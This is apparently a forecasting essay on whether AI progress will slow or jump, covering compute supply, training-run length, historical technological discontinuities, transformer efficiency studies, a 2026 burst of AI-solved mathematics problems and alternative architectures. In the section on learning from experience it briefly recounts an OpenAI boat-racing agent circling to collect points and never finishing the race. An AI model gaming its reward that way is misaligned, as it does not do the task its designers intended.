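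A fall in AI companies' share prices would make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares and might make lenders more cautious, but it would not cancel loans already committed. The interest rates that developers pay in 2027 will be a better sign of a credit squeeze than share prices. Large sites take about two years to build, so a squeeze in 2027 would mostly affect capacity due in 2029.

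### How long a training run should last

Developers have also made training runs larger by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of runs has grown about 40% a year since 2020. This can't continue for many more years, because a developer that waits can start with better software and chips, and may then get a better model from a shorter run.

Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that a run keeps the software and chips it starts with. If these improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length T achieves effective compute proportional to

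T × e^(−gT)

The first factor is the benefit of training for longer, and the second is the loss from starting earlier with worse technology. Their product is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses yearly gains of 3× for software and 1.35× for hardware, which multiply to about 4×. This makes g about 1.4 and the best training length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

On current trends, the longest training runs will reach this length around May 2027, though Epoch AI's range is August 2025 to September 2029. After that, compute per run would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold if the number of chips per run kept growing as before. Faster software progress would lower the limit further, to under six months at 6× a year, so a burst of AI-driven research would favour shorter runs.

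Training runs are still far below this limit. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI had put all the compute it had at the end of 2025 into one run of 8.6 months, with the chips working at 30% of their top speed, it could have done more than 20 times as many operations. This is an upper bound, because such a run would have left no compute for users or experiments, but it shows that competing uses limit training well before the physical supply of chips does.

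### What slower growth would cost

The annual growth factor for effective compute is the growth factor for training compute multiplied by the gain in software efficiency. If training compute grows 4× a year and software efficiency improves 3×, effective compute grows 12×. If training compute growth then falls to 2× a year, software efficiency has to improve 6× a year to keep effective compute growing at 12×.

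Raising the yearly factor from 3× to 6× requires research to go only 63% faster, because software would double its efficiency every 4.6 months instead of every 7.6. The required speed-up depends on how fast software is improving now, which Epoch AI puts at between 2× and 6× a year.

| Software factor now | Factor needed | Required speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 100% |
| 3× | 6× | 63% |
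| 6× | 12× | 39% |

If software progress stayed at 3×, effective compute would grow 6× a year. A level that would have taken three years to reach would then take about four years and two months.

It could be worse than that, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if experiment compute is the only thing that limits software progress. In their model, once growth has settled down,

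growth of software efficiency = (λ/β) × growth of experiment compute

where growth means doublings per year. λ measures how strongly extra compute speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. A fall from 4× to 2× a year halves the number of doublings, so if experiment compute slows as much as training compute, software progress halves too. In the example it would drop from 3× a year to about 1.7×, just when 6× was needed. Effective compute would grow only 3.5× a year.

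Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and where Becker works, found that the 50% horizon on software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute grew steadily over the same period, but its spending forecasts imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, the delay would be seven years.

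As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Horizons rose with training compute at a fairly constant rate over about four orders of magnitude, with some flattening at the top. This supports the link between training compute and horizons, but it doesn't test the assumption about research. In the model, extra researchers, human or artificial, make no difference, which rules out an AI-driven software explosion from the start. The model is best read as a forecast of what happens if automated researchers can't make up for scarce experiment compute. Two researchers at METR later listed compute among the bottlenecks that could make an AI-driven acceleration fizzle out, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

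### A slope from about 2028

Compute would keep growing even if spending on chips stayed flat. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit of computing power to 3, so the year's spending bought 2 units. If spending then stays flat and chips give 40% more computing power per dollar each year, the next three years add 2.8, 3.9 and 5.5 units. Ignoring chips that wear out, the stock grows 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third. The fall to 2× in the worked example is roughly the growth expected worldwide in the first year of flat spending.

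For the leading developers' compute to keep growing 4× a year once they can no longer take a larger share of the world's AI compute, Epoch AI calculates that world investment in AI would have to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $8 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. That seems possible only if AI is already speeding up the whole economy by then.

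Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes growth in training compute, cost and power as set to continue through 2030, while its essay on lead times predicts a slowdown soon. Much of this difference in emphasis disappears when training runs are considered separately from total compute. Shortages of chips and memory already limit total compute and will probably do so through 2027. For a while, the leading developers can grow faster than the total by renting a larger share of it and using more of that share for training, so their largest runs could keep growing four- or fivefold a year until about 2028. Between 2028 and 2030, growth in those runs should slow towards the growth rate of the world's compute supply, which is now 2.5- to 3-fold a year and could be lower by then if lenders pull back.

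A slowdown of this kind would still leave an enormous stock of chips. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and the total has kept growing quickly since. If researchers found a much more efficient way to train models in 2029, they could use it on existing chips without waiting for new factories.

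## How large past advances were and whether they came as jumps

Whether a more efficient training method would cause a jump depends on how large such advances tend to be, and history gives some idea.

### Measuring a jump

Suppose the last record was y₀ at time t₀, records had been rising by r units a year, and someone sets a new record y₁ at time t₁. The size of the discontinuity in years is

D = (y₁ − y₀)/r − (t₁ − t₀)

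The first term is the number of years of progress in the new record, and the second, which is subtracted from it, is the number of years people waited for that record. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so D is 95. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses logarithms. If records double every two years, an eightfold improvement is three doublings, or six years of progress.

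Subtracting the waiting time excludes advances that only make up for a standstill. If nothing happens for a century and then the century's expected progress arrives at once, D is zero, so the advance doesn't count as a jump under the AI Impacts (2019) method.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on what one measures. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram, but they were not clearly cheaper for the same energy. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was over 2,000 years ahead of the trend in how fast a short message could cross the Atlantic. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace (2020) points out in *Discontinuous progress in history* that a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

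The size of a jump also depends on the trend we assume. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was around 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they were following the steepening curve that naval records suggest. Similarly, someone who expects AI progress to accelerate will find fewer jumps in it than someone who expects a straight line.

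### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in 38 trends, from bridge spans to the speed of crossing the Atlantic. It counted a jump if it equaled at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and called it large if it equaled at least a hundred. It found 88 jumps, 39 of them large, but many were in trends so patchy that a jump meant little. Only 14 large jumps were clear departures from a well-established trend, and ten events produced all of them.

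These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain them. Even so, the average trend had only about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, clear jump. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found "big" discontinuities in 12 of 50 technologies, but by a looser standard.

Two of the AI Impacts trends involved AI, and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, was a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, but that estimate is based on just two years of earlier results.

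However, ten years of progress is a very high bar in a field as fast-moving as AI. Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year, which multiplies it almost ten million times in ten years. An advance worth two years of progress would be dramatic but still fall short of that bar.

Some past jumps came from new physics or enormous spending, and nuclear weapons involved both. Others came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft could fly at about 30 miles an hour, close to the record average speed of ocean liners in 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been about six years ahead of the trend. Aircraft did not have the 1,600-mile range needed to cross until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. The first non-stop transatlantic flight was therefore 351 years ahead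 of the trend for carrying a military load across the ocean, although aircraft had been getting faster all along.

A jump is often the start of faster growth. In 15 of the 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic put the record 140 years ahead of that trend, and the rate then rose to 5.7 degrees a year. Grace describes this pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for AI, a jump would be evidence that more fast progress will follow.

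### What the transformer was worth

The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the obvious test of what a new architecture can do. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected results from 231 models and fitted a scaling law in which the same amount of data and number of weights give a lower error each year. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months. After adding a term for the transformer, they estimated that the architecture lowered the avoidable part of the error by about 4.6%, and that an older design would have needed 7.2 times as much compute to do as well (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7 times).

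This gain equaled nearly two years of software progress. But developers were also doubling their training compute every six months, so software and compute together would have produced the same gain in about ten months.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments instead in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared transformers with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. They first swapped individual improvements in and out of a small model to measure how much compute each one saved. Most cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the tested changes since the LSTM cut it by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7.

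That is hard to reconcile with the trend Ho and colleagues found, which would compound to a factor of 22,000 between 2014 and 2023. They had warned that this figure was a naive extrapolation, partly because some inventions help large models more than small ones.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training both designs at a range of sizes and fitting the curve

avoidable error = A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the transformer's avoidable error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute at a fairly high error and 29 times as much at a lower one. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the scale of training in 2017 and 352 at the scale of 2023.

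| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of total (log terms) | Grows with scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% | Yes |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7× | 16% | Yes |
| Other changes | 2.6× | 12% | No |
| All together | about 3,360× | 100% | |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the savings multiply. The second row is the Chinchilla paper's correction to an earlier scaling law, which had led developers to put too much of their extra compute into larger models and too little into training on more text. "Other changes" include an estimated twofold saving from mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network for each token.

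Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer is much lower partly because their formula gives it the same percentage advantage at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the transformer mainly increased the rate of progress, bringing a moderate gain when it appeared and a much larger one over the next six years as developers trained bigger models.

### Why a large advance can look small in the laboratory

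A scale-dependent advance is a method whose benefit grows with the compute used. Given the two exponents above, the transformer's advantage grows as C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, so it almost doubles (1.9×) with each tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose a new architecture improves at the same rate relative to the transformer, but starts out slightly worse. These numbers are invented:

| Training compute (operations) | Efficiency relative to the old design |
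|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.7× |
| 10²⁰ | 2.5× |
| 10²² | 9× |
| 10²⁴ | 33× |
| 10²⁶ | 120× |

A laboratory that tested the idea only at 10¹⁸ operations would drop it, but a company that tried it at 10²⁶, a fifth of the largest known run, would need 120 times less compute. If effective compute is growing twelvefold a year, as in the example in the previous section, that saving equals almost two years of progress in one step. A neglected design could therefore cause a jump, though a much smaller one than most people mean by a leap to superintelligence.

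Developers can guard against missing such a design by testing it at several sizes and comparing the slopes. This takes more compute, and small runs can also make a poor design look promising. A later Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale fail at large scale.

Scale dependence also makes the speed of software progress hard to define. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger transformers that all use mixture of experts, with nothing new invented along the way. Their efficiency grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Tom Davidson guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) that AI companies avoid most of this distortion by measuring their progress every few months.

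Epoch AI finds the evidence for scale dependence suggestive but shaky. The experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extends the curves by roughly four orders of magnitude. The result is sensitive to the curves' exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller, their total ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

Better data is the main rival explanation. Epoch AI notes that AI kept improving over a period when training compute hardly grew, which is easier to explain by better data than by methods that depend on scale. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), discussed in the section on data, compares training recipes and text collections and also supports this explanation. But its comparison starts in 2019, after the transformer had arrived, and goes no higher than 10¹⁹ operations,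 so it would have missed most of the benefit of any recipe that works best at large scale.

According to Epoch AI's essay, the error bars on existing estimates of software progress range from about 1.1× to 300× a year, and most of these estimates don't account for better data or for how gains vary with scale. The essay's best guess is about 10× a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. That is higher than the 2× to 6× that Epoch AI uses elsewhere, partly because it includes gains from later training stages such as reinforcement learning. This uncertainty about the normal rate makes it hard to say how many years of progress any single invention was worth.

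### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In many of their examples, including three-digit arithmetic, scores stayed close to random guessing until models reached a certain size, then rose steeply.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these apparent jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model earns a point only if it gets all ten right. A model that gets each token right 60% of the time will answer 0.6% of questions correctly. At 80% per token the score is 11%, at 90% it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. The underlying skill improves gradually, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer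 and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, most of the sudden rises became smooth curves. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

A smoother score makes such changes easier to forecast, but it doesn't make them less abrupt for users. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid.

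### Reasoning models and Claude Mythos Preview

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, arrived in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones gained as much on science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute, although each answer cost more to produce. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, so this gain equals about 11 months of progress.

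Measuring only how well a model predicts text can miss gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same error at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

Those 22 points would take about 17 months at 15.5 points a year, the rate Anthropic measured for its own models up to late 2025. OpenAI released the models 11 months apart, so the gain came about half a year sooner than it would have at that rate. This estimate is very rough, and the two companies' scores may not be fully comparable.

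Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known candidate for a jump since then. Anthropic announced it in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and scored both on a capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. On Anthropic's graph, the scores are about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of eight points would normally have taken about six months rather than two, so D is about four months.

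Anthropic also fitted two straight lines to its scores, one before a chosen breakpoint and one after it. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rises 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break one model later, it rises 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4. The estimate changes this much when the break moves by one model, so a few data points can establish little about a new trend.

Larger scale could explain much of the gain. Mythos Preview seems to belong to a new tier of models above the Opus series, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that its training took about 10²⁷ operations. That would be roughly on the industry's long-run trend for compute, but it could still be a large step for Anthropic if its earlier models were below that trend. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, returned to the old capability trend. That fits with the extra size having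 produced the jump, though Opus 4.7 may also have come too soon to benefit from whatever Anthropic had learned.

Anthropic credited specific advances by human researchers and said that its AI models had given them no significant help. It kept the details secret, so outsiders can't separate the effect of these advances from the effect of scale. If Anthropic had finished the same model four months later, the model would have been on the trend.

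### The burst in mathematics

Progress in mathematics was much more dramatic this year. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them in their titles and abstracts. AI systems, or mathematicians relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in the six months to early December 2026. The previous record for a whole year was four, in 1984 and again in 2008. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was resolved in November.

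Since 1975, people had resolved a little over 1% of the top 300 problems per year. AI resolved almost a third of them in half a year, which would have taken people over 25 years at the old rate. AI Impacts would call that a moderate discontinuity, if one treats the six months as a single step.

Only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300 are counterexamples, compared with a quarter of the human results over the past decade. This counts against the suspicion of some mathematicians that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes do by searching through cases.

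OpenAI's results on 372 problems, published in a single day on 6 October 2026, followed a build-up. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the website that tracks the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed 111 of them from "open" to "solved", although some had been solved years earlier (Quanta Magazine, 2026). In October 2025 OpenAI announced solutions to ten Erdős problems, but these turned out to be in the literature already. In August 2026 its Astra model solved ten major open problems using tokens worth about $2,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

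For that release, OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). The model made progress on 372 of them, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372, or about 6% of all those posed, and settled special cases of many others. Each result took about three hours of computing on average.

A burst like this doesn't require a jump in ability. Open problems are by definition the ones that people have failed to solve, so the easier ones have already gone from the list. An AI can improve for years below that level without solving anything on it. Suppose problems have difficulties spread along a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, and an AI solves every problem below its own ability. If its ability rises by exactly 5 points every six months, the results look like this:

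| Month | Ability | Total solved | Solved in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 0.1% | |
| 6 | 90 | 2% | 2% |
| 12 | 95 | 16% | 14% |
| 18 | 100 | 50% | 34% |

In this invented example, the last six months resemble the burst of 2026, even though ability rose no faster than before. There was a similar effect when aircraft gained enough range to cross the Atlantic. Copying makes the effect larger, because a company can use a model on thousands of problems at once as soon as it is good enough, while a human specialist may spend years on one.

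The counts of solved problems can't show whether ability also jumped. If ability had risen smoothly, AI should have solved easier problems before harder ones. Binder finds that AI solved famous and less famous problems at similar rates, but this is little evidence about difficulty, since people had also solved both at similar rates. The build-up from 2025 fits either smooth progress or a series of small jumps.

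Measurements from outside mathematics suggest that ability did start improving faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 models that OpenAI had tested on predicting text from its own code. The error, measured as a logarithm, fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026. Nine months at the new rate would bring more progress than five years at the old one. Several successive models contributed to the faster fall, so this is a change of slope, like the one in superconductors, rather than a single step.

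But the old rate may be a poor baseline. The LessWrong user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that the results of two years of research then appeared together in a single model around March 2026. Further rounds of scaling followed quickly because the company had plenty of compute it hadn't yet used for this. If so, much of the acceleration was catching up, and AI Impacts' rule would exclude that part. The new models would still be much better at mathematics than the old ones, so the catch-up could have helped cause the burst.

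A better test would be to give successive models the same list of open problems, with the same compute for each attempt, and publish the failures along with the successes. In the example above, the share solved rises from 2% to 16% to 50%, which are equal steps along the bell curve. A jump in ability would appear as one step much longer than the rest.

Proving theorems does little to improve the next AI system. But if smooth progress crossed a similar threshold in AI research, the resulting burst of discoveries could cause a jump in AI capability.

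## New architectures: what each would have to change

A design that replaced the transformer would have to do at least one of four things better. It could learn more from each example, which would ease the data limit, or reach the same ability with less computation, which would ease the compute limit. It could keep learning after its release, so that its work became a source of data. Or it could reason without writing out every step, which might reduce the computation needed for hard problems. So far, the most advanced proposals reduce the computation needed, and there has been much less progress on the shortage of data.

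### Attention and its cost

For each token, a transformer computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. The query encodes what information would help at this point in the text, the key encodes what kind of information the token can provide, and the value holds the information itself. The model compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token, turns the matches into percentages and adds up the values, weighted by those percentages. In "Maria locked the office because she was leaving", attention at "she" can draw mostly on the value for "Maria".

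A text of T tokens therefore needs about T²/2 comparisons each time the model applies attention. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens, 2 million for 2,000, and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that this quadratic growth in computation is inherent in attention, so a design that needs much less computation has to leave something out or approximate attention.

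How much a cheaper design saves depends on the length of the text. Suppose attention takes up a tenth of the computation per token at 8,000 tokens. These numbers are invented:

| Length of text | Attention, per token | Everything else, per token | Saving if attention were free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 80,000 tokens | 1.0 | 0.9 | 53% |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 12.5 | 0.9 | 93% |

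Linear attention, the main alternative to standard attention, becomes faster in real systems at about 8,000 tokens, according to *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026). Developers do most pre-training on fairly short passages, where linear attention makes little difference. It helps agents much more, because they read long files and long records of their own work.

### Hybrid models

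State-space models and linear attention replace the growing store of keys and values with a summary of fixed size. In one common version the summary is a matrix S, and a new token with key k and value v changes it by the delta rule:

S_new = S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Sk is what the matrix currently returns for the key k, so the bracket is the error in its memory, and β sets how much of that error the update corrects. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the matrix returns exactly v for k after the update. Each update takes the same amount of compute however long the text is, so total compute grows in proportion to T.

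The drawback is that the matrix has a fixed capacity. If each key has 128 numbers, the matrix can hold at most 128 associations without interference, and later ones partly overwrite earlier ones. *HydraHead* (2026) gives this as the reason pure linear attention has trouble finding a distant detail or copying a passage exactly. *Priming* (2026) reports a similar weakness in pure state-space models.

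Mamba, the best-known state-space model, produced tokens five times as fast as a transformer of similar size and was more accurate, according to *A Transformer Alternative Emerges*, but its designers tested only fairly small versions, with fewer than 3 billion weights. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that Mamba and other models without full-attention layers have stayed below 15 billion weights, while several much larger models combine a minority of full-attention layers with layers that need less computation.

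The largest test so far is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights and can read a million tokens at once. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 layers with linear attention and 24 with full attention, and describes the design as essentially a scaled-up version of Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion weights from 2025. K3 came fourth of 580 models on the Artificial Analysis index, with 57.1 points to Claude Fable 5's 59.9, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. So a mostly linear model can come close to the best transformers at full scale.

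But despite its thorough redesign, K3 improved on K2 by only about as much as a normal year of software progress would. In its announcement, Kimi (2026) reports a gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5× over K2, which came out a year earlier. That figure includes the effects of better data and training methods as well as the new layers. Epoch AI estimates that a normal year of software progress brings a gain of 2× to 6×.

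In November, Moonshot also replaced the 24 full-attention layers. In K3.1 Pro, a learned index selects at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token to attend to, or about 0.2% of the positions in a million-token text.

There is little sign that hybrids learn more from each token, but they may ease the data limit indirectly. *Priming* points out that they let developers run more practice attempts in the same time during reinforcement learning, and attempts at tasks with checkable results provide training data.

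### Looped models and reasoning without words

A reasoning model has to pass each step of its thinking through a written token. Choosing one token out of 130,000 conveys about 17 bits, while the internal state behind that choice consists of thousands of numbers. A looped transformer keeps more of the work in the internal state by running the same layers several times:

h_(r+1) = F(h_r)

Here h_r is the internal state after r passes, and F is a block of layers that uses the same weights on every pass. Running 12 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 24 separate layers but requires half as many weights.

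*Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results. Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion weights, can use more passes without retraining. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for everyday descriptions, extra passes soon stop helping. The speeds come from a separate test of the same model.

| Passes | HellaSwag score | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 58.5% | 726 |
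| 16 | 64.7% | 380 |
| 32 | 65.2% | 201 |

Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models trained on the same 250 billion tokens. A looped model that ran 12 layers twice scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for an ordinary model with 24 separate layers. But the looped model was worse at predicting text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, was 7.90, against 7.40 for the ordinary model. Looped models that reached 24 layers in other ways did less well in mathematics. Compared with the ordinary model, eight layers run three times scored 0.9 points lower, six run four times scored 0.5 points higher, and four run six times scored 4.5 points lower.

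If the twelve-layer result held for large models, looping would let them learn to reason better from the same text, which would help with a data shortage. But it is one of several results, and they are mixed. K3 is also 800 times the size of Huginn.

Training methods for looped models are also improving. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a family of these models called Ouro. Other researchers later trained an Ouro model with 2.6 billion weights by crediting every pass for a correct answer, instead of only the last pass. Its score on 500 mathematics problems rose from 71.6% to 86.0%.

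Extra passes use more computation, so looping doesn't ease the compute limit unless the model applies them only to the tokens that need them. Mixture-of-Recursions, a design that chooses the number of passes for each token, used about a quarter less computation than an ordinary transformer and scored 0.6 points higher on average. Le and colleagues stress that using less computation may not make a system faster, because tokens that finish early can leave parts of the chip idle.

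### Memory that lasts

Developers normally freeze a model's weights before release, so the model keeps nothing from its context window, the text it can read at one time. An agent that has spent a week learning a company's software can rely only on its notes the following week. Training the model further on each day's work tends to damage its older skills, because those skills depend on the same weights.

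Google's Nested Learning is meant to avoid this by adding layers of memory that update at different speeds. The fast layers can adapt to the current text while the slow ones keep older knowledge. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes HOPE, a design built this way that also learns how to learn. Google's first published tests used models of up to 1.3 billion weights. No one has yet shown that such a model could get better at a real job for months without getting worse at other things.

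Lasting memory could speed up progress a great deal if copies of a model could pool what they learn. If 10,000 copies each worked eight hours a day, together they would gain 80,000 hours of experience, or about 40 working years, every day. But much of that experience would be repetitive, and merging 10,000 sets of changes into one network is a hard problem.

### World models

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not think that scaling language models will lead to human-level AI. He proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, instead. A JEPA for video compresses each scene into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the embedding of what comes next. A model that predicted every pixel would waste much of its capacity on details such as the flicker of leaves, which are unpredictable and rarely matter. Training a JEPA favours embeddings that leave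 out such details and keep predictable information, such as the path of a ball. Designers have to prevent the model from giving every scene the same embedding, because its predictions would then be perfect but useless.

If the model also predicts the effects of an action, a robot can simulate several actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video, followed by less than 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot running the model could then move objects it had never seen, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the magazine Transformer. This kind of planning works only on fairly short and specific tasks for now. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to extend it to more general ones.

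The head of Odyssey, another company in the field, described today's general-purpose world models to the magazine as "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". The next step would take far more data, ideally first-person video of ordinary tasks. Such video is scarcer than text, so world models could replace one data shortage with another. Some start-ups already pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry.

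Language models may also already have some kind of world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT model on move lists from the board game Othello and found that its internal activity represented the board, even though it had never been given the board itself. However, in a later experiment, transformers learned to predict New York driving directions almost perfectly, but the map implied by their internal states was full of impossible routes.

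### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind until 2026, objects to the training data more than to the network. He is betting that superintelligence will come from systems that learn by acting and observing the results, without imitating people. The idea goes back to his doctoral supervisor, Rich Sutton, who also argued in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use a lot of computing power usually beat attempts to build in human knowledge.

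In the 1980s, Sutton and Andrew Barto described a way to learn from experience before the final result is known:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the reward the system expects from situation s onwards, r is any reward it has just received, and s′ is the next situation. The learning rate α sets the size of the correction, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. Suppose a game program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, then at 70% after the next moves. With no reward yet, an α of 0.1 and a γ of 1, it raises its estimate for the earlier position to 52%. The program can make this correction without human examples and before the game ends.

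The best result of this kind is still AlphaZero's victory over the chess program Stockfish. Chess has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games quickly, and the result of each game is clear. But a manager may never find out which of last year's decisions raised this year's sales. Scores can also be misleading. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the agents went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

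Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised over $1 billion in April 2026 and has no product yet. Nobody knows whether its approach works without a good simulator. Where one exists, developers already use much of the approach to train ordinary language models through verifiable rewards, so it may spread without a break from present methods.

### Designs found by AI, and Altman's bet

AI systems have begun to improve the software they run on. Dubach writes that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write and refine programs, sped up one part of Gemini by 23%, which cut the model's training time by 1%. This implies the part had taken only about 5% of the training time. At Moonshot, an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on a chip.

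Gains like these make an existing design run faster, but only up to a limit. If a training run uses 40% of its chips' capacity, perfect software could make it at most 2.5 times faster. Neither system has found a successor to the transformer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an audience of students, "I bet there is another new architecture to find," with as big a gain as transformers had over LSTMs. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as a retreat from Altman's earlier claim that OpenAI knew how to build human-level AI. That may read too much into the remark, because Altman was recommending a promising research topic, which he expected AI to help with, and did not claim to have found anything. OpenAI has also hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new architectures, and Demis Hassabis of Google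 DeepMind sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

Estimates of the transformer's advantage in the previous section's studies range from 7× to 350×, depending on method and scale. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, that equals about 10 to 28 months of progress. Altman's breakthrough would be a major event, but it would produce superintelligence only if AI were already close.

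The gains from a successor to the transformer might arrive more abruptly than the transformer's did. Developers had to build larger clusters before they got most of the transformer's benefit. Those clusters exist now, so a successor could show most of its advantage in its first large training run.

### Byrnes's case for a much larger jump

Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who thinks a single gaming chip could be enough for human-level AI, expects a far larger break than Altman does. In 2025 he argued that language models will never become superintelligent, but that a different, brain-like kind of AI will, and that it will take at most two years to go from obscurity to superintelligence.

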